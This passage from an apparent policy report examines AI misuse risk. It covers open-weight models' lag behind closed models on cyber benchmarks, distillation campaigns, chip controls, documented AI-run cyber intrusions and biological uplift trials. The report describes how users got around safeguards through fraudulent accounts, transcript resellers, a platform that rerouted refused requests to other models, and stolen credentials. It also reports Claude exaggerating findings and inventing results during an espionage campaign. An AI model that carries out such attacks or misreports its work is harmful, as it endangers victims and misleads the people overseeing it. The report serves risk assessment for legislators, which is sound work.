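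The lag also depends on the length and type of task. AISI found a longer lag on attacks with many steps than on short exercises, though it had fewer simulations than short tasks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Z.ai's own figures for its open-weight model GLM-5.3 also differ by stage of attack. The model scored 84.5 per cent at finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but 54 per cent on ExploitBench, well behind their 78 and 76.5.

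All these measurements count from when a developer releases, or at least announces, a closed model. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons, so a capability may have existed for some time before anyone outside the company could measure it. This delay gives society more time only if the developer uses it to warn a government or help defenders.

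A measured lag also shows only how old a capability was when open-weight models matched it, whereas a legislature wants to know when today's frontier capabilities will become downloadable. AISI warned that its July result could not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within weeks of that warning.

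For planning against misuse, a range of four to ten months seems more sensible than a single figure. The short end suits narrow tasks that resemble public tests, and the long end suits unfamiliar work with many steps. The lag may matter less to an attacker, however, because CAISI measured the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, while customers get the versions with the safeguards on. A weaker model that anyone can download may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one behind a company's controls. It may also be cheaper. AISI put the cost of a full run through its simulated attack at about $85 for the closed models and $46 for GLM-5.2.

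### From a server to a home computer

Most leading open-weight models are too large to run on a personal computer. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes even in a compressed format. A consumer graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes. An attacker who rents the hardware leaves a customer record, and the rental company can close the account.

That obstacle is temporary as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card match frontier models' performance within a year. On this estimate, a capability that appears in a closed model in January could run on an ordinary gaming computer by the following January, where no company could notice misuse. The estimate is based on benchmarks, and small models may do worse at the long tasks that larger open-weight models already struggle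 with.

### Distillation

Developers of open-weight models can shorten the lag by distilling closed ones. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes unauthorised distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributes to seven Chinese AI developers. Anthropic does not sell its models in China. It says the developers got around this restriction by using thousands of fraudulent accounts, or by buying transcripts from resellers who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic reports how many exchanges it observed for five of the seven.

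| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

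Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, producing nearly 3 million exchanges in a day at its peak. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept the exchanges as training material.

Anthropic has better evidence of the scale of this copying than of its effect. The company can count requests to its own service, but it cannot see how much they improved a rival's model. It also has a commercial interest in portraying its competitors as copyists. Its experiments do suggest that the effect can be large. Anthropic found that distillation gave significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected, and that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the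 exchanges contained little about either. If so, a developer that wants a better general assistant may unintentionally spread dangerous abilities.

GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate distillation from a developer's own work. Anthropic reports that, before the model's release, Z.ai's researchers tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable but gave up because of its protections. They then turned to another American company's leading model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Z.ai's explanation, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), is that it trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model card adds that the capability "developed faster than we expected". Both accounts can be true. If they are, better protection against distillation would slow such a developer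 without stopping it.

GLM-5.2's successor was announced only two months later, with an ExploitBench score more than twice as high. All of the improvement came from later stages of training on the same base model. A developer can therefore sharply shorten its lag behind the leading laboratories without a huge new training run that might alert outsiders.

Restricting access to a closed model delays distillation because people without access cannot collect its answers. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders and saw no attempts to distil it. Even so, an open-weight model with comparable scores on ExploitBench appeared within about five months.

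### Chip controls

A shortage of computing power lengthens the lag by making it slower and more expensive for followers to train and test new models. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers have been able to rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026).

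Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited by the Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If Moonshot is the only company publishing strong models and each is two months behind when it appears, a release every six months would mean that the lag rises from two months to eight before dropping again, an average of five. With a release once a year, it would rise from two months to fourteen, an average of eight. A company short of chips would probably also be further behind on the day of release, which would increase these figures.

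In practice Moonshot has rivals, and an attacker can use whichever model is best. Rules aimed at China also leave American developers free to publish weights. On Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese company had stopped publishing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, attackers would have been left with Ergo, about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

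### Delayed and withheld releases

A developer can also lengthen the lag by delaying the release of its weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it tested the model's safety controls and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model's download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, although one user can account for many of these.

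The two-week delay was short compared with a lag of several months. It mainly gave a few defenders a head start, which is the purpose of an adaptation buffer. Z.ai alone decided how long it would last, and no other developer has to follow its example.

Withholding the weights altogether makes a bigger difference. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but in April 2026 it withheld those of its new model, Muse Spark. Epoch AI's index placed Muse Spark roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that Z.ai released the same week, was roughly level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, it could have immediately cut open-weight models' lag on that index from about eight months to two.

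## What attackers have done with AI in cyber operations

Cyber attacks have left a better record than most other misuse of AI, because AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do and security firms can examine the victims' computers.

A large intrusion used to take a team of specialists to find a way in, write the software and sort through the stolen data. AI can reduce the work an expert has to do, which lets one person attack more victims. It can also give novices expertise they lack. This second use matters more to a legislature because it creates attackers who could not have attacked before. It is also harder to prove, since the record of an attack rarely shows what the attacker could have done without AI.

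### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts for which investigators had recorded enough detail to match the user's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They counted 13,873 actions in all.

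They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and how much damage the user did or could have done. Security analysts usually multiply such factors, which makes the risk zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that incomplete cases would still show up, such as a criminal who had built a harmful program but not yet used it. A high score means a case deserves attention, whether or not an attack succeeded.

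Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Requests for help building attack tools fell by 12 per cent, while requests for help exploring the accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9 per cent, which suggests that more users had already broken in. Of the 832 users, 560 used Claude to help write malware, but only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

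Technical skill did little to explain who scored highly. Skill is part of the score, so the researchers removed it before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user employed predicted scores equally poorly, as did the choice of product. Four in five users worked with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, but their scores were no different from those of people who used the ordinary chat window.

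Guru and colleagues conclude that users are moving towards riskier activities without becoming more skilled. This conclusion is weaker because the data come from one company and include only people it caught. If the most skilled and dangerous users escape detection, the link between skill and risk will look weaker than it is.

The researchers also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33 to 56 per cent. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to catch a riskier user, relative to a low-risk one, within six months. That would be a big improvement, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

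### From a state's hackers to a lone operator

A Chinese state-sponsored group received the highest possible score, 100. It used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each did. It stood out because it had Claude carry out the operation, while most users only asked for advice or code.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the group behind the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing its activity, banning accounts and notifying victims. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved each major step, such as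 the move from scouting to attack and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic based that percentage on the pace and volume of requests, so it measures how much work Claude did, not how much the work mattered. The few minutes of human effort included the decision to attack. Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group was well funded and professionally organised, so its campaign is good evidence that AI saves experts labour but little evidence of how much it helps novices.

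In September 2026 Anthropic published cases from the following months that involved a wider range of attackers. One was an espionage operation that the company linked to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence. The operation mainly targeted Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic staff, but also pursued makers of military drones. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component manufacturers, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. When security products began to recognise the attackers' tools, AI agents replaced them, so each detection helped defenders for less time than it once did.

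Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another attack, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

In a third case, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist combined the stolen data with records from earlier leaks and published a search engine that let users look up by name people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic says the activist built the entire platform alone.

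| Operator | Reach | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 targets, a handful entered | 80–90 per cent of the tactical work | Chose targets and approved each major step |
| Russia-linked group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Work at every stage, some of it on a schedule with nobody involved | Chose targets and adjusted the automated work |
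| ShinyHunters affiliates | Credentials for over 40 companies' cloud systems in one 34-hour theft | Nearly all of the work in that theft | Set general goals and profited from the data |
| Lone activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered | Long stretches of work with little supervision | Chose targets and published the data |

Anthropic gave a percentage only for the Chinese group, so the cases can't be ranked by how much of the work AI did. The company chose these cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse.

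One of its headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers," but the cases support a narrower claim, that such attacks no longer require many attackers. It is unclear how skilled the lone activist was beforehand. Anthropic also describes a group in China whose automated search for unknown software flaws produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. Two of its members were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations.

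The best evidence that AI supplied expertise is that the criminals, according to Anthropic, often did not understand the systems they were robbing and left the details to Claude. One affiliate also left their own server exposed, which an expert would be less likely to do.

All of the operations relied on kinds of attack that defenders had seen before, but AI agents made them cheaper by doing work that attackers once had to hire people for. Anthropic expects this to make less valuable targets worth attacking. A small charity or regional hospital that might not have been worth a week of an expert's time could be worth an afternoon of supervising AI agents. More automation did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

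The same cases show that a company can't always trace misuse of its service to the attacker's own account. The activist ran the whole month-long campaign on credentials stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to be the customers' own. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates also used credentials they found during their break-ins. The developer can still detect this kind of misuse.

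### What Google's investigators found

Only Anthropic can see how its users divided the work with Claude, so outside researchers can't easily check its figures. Google publishes a separate series of reports, based partly on the work of its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Over a year, Google's reports describe a fast change in attackers' use of AI from a low starting point.

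By November 2025, Google had found the first malware that queried an AI model while running, but considered it "still nascent". In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were only beginning to show interest in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

By May, criminals had apparently used AI to build a zero-day exploit, a program that attacks a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls it the first such case its analysts had identified. The analysts had high confidence that a model had helped, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, but they had no record of the conversation with the model. The criminals intended to use the program against many victims at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began. SiliconANGLE's *Google says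 criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered them.

Google found that attackers most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, as other users do. The exploit attracted attention but was not representative of how attackers used AI.

In September, Google reported that an attacker seeking money had used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). The report drew on Mandiant's investigations as well as activity on Google's own platforms, according to CyberInsider. Evidence from victims' systems is especially useful because it can reveal attackers whom no AI company has caught. The same month, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving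 Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Anthropic reached much the same conclusion from different data.

Two months later Google announced the first fully automated AI cyberattack, which it attributed to Russian-speaking hackers. Anthropic had made a similar claim a year earlier about the Chinese group's attack, but had called it "largely executed without human intervention", and people had approved every major step. In the new case, an AI agent wrote and launched the attacks without human involvement. But the agent went after flaws that the software makers had already fixed, so it threatened organisations that had been slow to install the updates (Markovic 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The tools also gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces (Otto 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated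 AI cyberattack*). A careful defender might notice such an attack quickly, though possibly not in time to react.

Google and Anthropic both sell AI to defenders, which gives them a reason to portray attackers as formidable, but a company also embarrasses itself by reporting that criminals used its model. A more basic problem is that neither company directly measured how much AI helped attackers. Investigators can only estimate this from how fast an operation moved and how few people it needed. The evidence is strong that AI makes attacks faster and lets fewer people carry them out, but weaker on how many attackers could not have attacked at all without AI.

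### The jump in April 2026

All the misuse Anthropic documented in these reports involved models that any customer could use. The cyber cases of September 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. But the best models became much more capable while those operations were under way.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year instead of 2.8-fold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's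 GPT-5.5, which followed in April, far exceeded even the faster trend.

AISI could not say by how much. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, so the test was too easy to reveal its limit. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its full set and estimated the times for the rest. AISI also capped how much text the models could process on each task, which understates what they can do. It did not know whether April was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

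Longer simulations gave similar results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack "The Last Ones". It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. AISI noted that this improvement came from further work on the same model, without a new release. A government that tests a model only once, before its launch, can therefore underestimate the capabilities of the version customers later use.

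Models from more than one company made this jump. On AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the gap between them is within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected six to eighteen months to pass before another company released a model with similar cyber abilities, but it took only a few weeks.

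Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

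AI's progress in finding flaws, a separate skill, is less certain. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 large organisations was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. Epoch AI cautions that these organisations were also spending much more on the search, partly with credits from Anthropic's defensive programme, Project Glasswing, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily checked software that developers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

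### What the older models imply for timing

A rule that applied only to models as capable as Mythos Preview would have covered none of the models in Anthropic's cyber cases. Such a rule would start too late and at too high a capability level if lawmakers want to reduce data theft. For lawmakers worried about attacks that shut down hospitals or power grids, the cases are an early warning, since they ended in theft, extortion and espionage.

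Criminals may want to use the strongest models even though no misuse of them has been recorded. One Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the criminal wanted access to a Claude model it had not yet released and tried more than a dozen ways of getting it, all of which failed. Limited access and stronger safeguards probably explain much of the lack of recorded misuse. Some misuse may also have gone undetected, or most attackers may already have had what they needed from cheaper models.

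Published cases also reach legislators late. Anthropic detected the Chinese group in September 2025 and told the public in November. Its study of banned accounts appeared in June 2026 and includes activity up to 15 months old. The attackers were also using models below the frontier, so a legislature that relies on such reports learns what an earlier generation of models made possible. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber use of its Mythos models. By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for about two weeks, and that model scored nearly as well as Mythos Preview on a test of building attacks.

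## How far AI helps with biological weapons

AI can help with the information needed for a biological attack, but information is only one of the barriers, because the attack also requires a physical weapon. Even an attacker with perfect instructions has to find equipment and a place to work, carry out delicate procedures by hand, and obtain materials, which is harder where suppliers screen DNA orders. By contrast, an AI agent can do nearly all of the work of a computer intrusion, which takes place entirely on computers.

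AI companies have published far fewer cases of biological misuse than of hacking, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task and compare the results.

### The first trials

The early trials involved only written work. In 2024 RAND reported that it had asked small teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. OpenAI recruited 50 experts and 50 students and gave half of them GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials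 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, describes OpenAI's result as at most mild uplift, without statistical significance. Both trials tested models that are now several generations old.

In 2025 researchers began to test people in laboratories, on a very small scale. An Anthropic study with eight participants found no evidence of uplift. Results from a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, five of them with AI, suggested that AI helped, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive. The result was clearer in a planning trial at Anthropic the same year, where participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 1.70 times as high.

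### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in summer 2025. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. All participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

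The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. With AI, 69 per cent of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect, but an effect much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely.

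So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12 per cent to complete the central tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

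### Novices against experts on paper

Another trial published in February 2026, conducted without a laboratory, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

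Experts had also taken four of the tests, using the internet but not AI, and the novices with AI outperformed them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have held them back. On many tests the models alone did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection described a smaller planning trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection compared novices using a pre-launch version of its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and concluded that neither gave material uplift. It acknowledged that the sample was small, that one participant's result was far from the others and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

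Reflection used this comparison to judge how much danger Beam would add to what was already available. That is reasonable for one company, but it could mislead if every developer relied on it. Each new model could help an attacker only slightly more than the last, and the total help could become large without any single release looking dangerous.

### Why high scores and poor laboratory results can both be true

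The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in laboratory work. The leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But experts write such questions and know which details to include. A novice may leave out an important detail and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

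Wrong answers were common in the Active Site trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before they started, which required reasoning but no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 completed the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), not 21 per cent (12 of 56).

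If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, but only such a trial can show whether better advice leads to better laboratory work.

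Experts also disagree about how much protection a lack of practice provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish between basic techniques, which people can learn in days with supervision or weeks without it, and the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They argue that security experts rely too much on inexperience as a barrier, because some dangerous work needs only the basic techniques. The Active Site trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard, but only one in fifteen completed all three central tasks.

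Current models lack some of that judgement themselves. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the knowledge they needed but had not applied it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built from images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT also report that professional scientists get less help from AI at the bench than in their other work, as Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

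Arithmetic also explains part of the gap. Suppose a project requires five things to go right, and a novice has a 60 per cent chance with each. The chance that all five go right is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If AI raises one of these chances to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises only to about 12 per cent.

A trained biologist with a laboratory might have a 95 per cent chance with each of the other four steps. The same help would then raise the chance of completing all five from 49 to 73 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real steps depend on one another, but the example shows why advice that adds 4 percentage points for a novice could add 24 for someone who has already overcome the physical barriers.

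*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates did a planning task and scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5, in a project to speed up legitimate research, proposed changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient.

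### Safeguards before proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include stronger security for the model's weights and filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's planning trials contributed to the decision. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

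Anthropic made its decision nine months before Active Site published its laboratory results. Those results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave novices only modest help with practical work. But the trial did not test whether AI helps people plan an attack, obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so it cannot show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

Companies also need time to build safeguards. METR estimates that recent biological filters took teams of engineers months to develop. It argues that companies should have filters ready before a trial shows that they need them. Using the filters early also gives developers time to find weaknesses and make them block fewer harmless scientific questions.

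These protections were incomplete. Nearly 90 per cent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from models with safeguards. However, most of them used models other than Opus 4, so this is weak evidence about the stricter protections.

The safeguards of 2025 were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. According to Anthropic, its tests clearly showed that Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company can no longer say that with confidence about its newest models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with filters that block a much wider range of dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

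### The scientists in Anthropic's cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. It believed that no other private company had published such evidence. All the users were working scientists, some with links to state or military institutions. They had used hidden routes to reach Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

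The first investigation began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The grant was for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The application described the work as civilian, but a military research institute was to carry it out. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

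In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain in nature, or help someone create one. Filters kept the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models for this, so the researcher relied on two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these two models provided mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies.

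The other three cases mostly got past the filters. A customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Another researcher built a collection of venom components, saying it was for developing painkillers and other medicines. The third redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, which could indicate a hidden purpose or ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

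Anthropic could not settle such questions from conversations alone. Even the scientists may not have known the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed thousands of people who believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It now wants to reserve its most advanced biological capabilities for users whose identity and institution it has checked.

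These cases are poor evidence about novices. The scientists already had training, colleagues and, in several cases, access to laboratories, so AI mainly saved them time. A novice would be asking AI for expertise they lacked. Anthropic also selected cases with an ambiguous purpose, while an unskilled attacker is more likely to state an obviously harmful aim and be refused. Novices may therefore have tried even though none appear in the five cases.

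In these cases, safeguards pushed one researcher towards weaker models but pushed the covert platform towards a different company. A precaution protects less when only some developers take it than when the whole industry does.

### What this means for each kind of actor

The best evidence suggests that mid-2025 models gave untrained people modest help in the laboratory. Models from 2026 give better advice, but no laboratory trial has yet measured how much more a novice can achieve with them.

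There is less evidence about terrorist groups. The participants in the Active Site trial worked alone, whereas a group can divide the work or recruit someone with training. One trained member could make practical progress with advice that is useless to a novice. METR considers trials with teams of experts much harder to run than trials with novices, but wants researchers to start developing them now.

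States already employ scientists and own laboratories, so AI is more likely to speed up their work than to make it possible. In Anthropic's cases, researchers linked to states got around restrictions to use American models, but the cases don't show that any state has used one to build a weapon. None of the trials or cases involved organised criminals.

All of these judgements rest partly on old models.

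| Evidence | Models | Results published | Age of the models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planning trial | GPT-4 | January 2024 | 10 months |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models at the start of the trial in June 2025 | February 2026 | About 8 months or more |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 and older models | February 2026 | About 9 months or more |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | The models in the Active Site trial | November 2026 | Mostly 16 months or more |
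| Reflection | A pre-launch version of Beam | November 2026 | New |

The Active Site trial was more rigorous than Reflection's, but four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Reflection avoided this delay by running a small trial without laboratory work. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. Staffing was a bigger obstacle, since the trial took four people more than a year.

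METR's author proposes running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests for the models released in between. This would work for closed models, because a company can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem, but not for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as in other tests, four to ten months, a trial that takes eight months to report on a closed model may reveal a danger only after anyone can download a model with the same ability.

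## How quickly governments have acted

A government that has evidence of a danger still has to write a rule, pass it and give companies time to comply, so the case for waiting depends on how long those steps take. A legislature can wait for good evidence if it can act within weeks, but if it needs two years, it has to start before the danger is visible.

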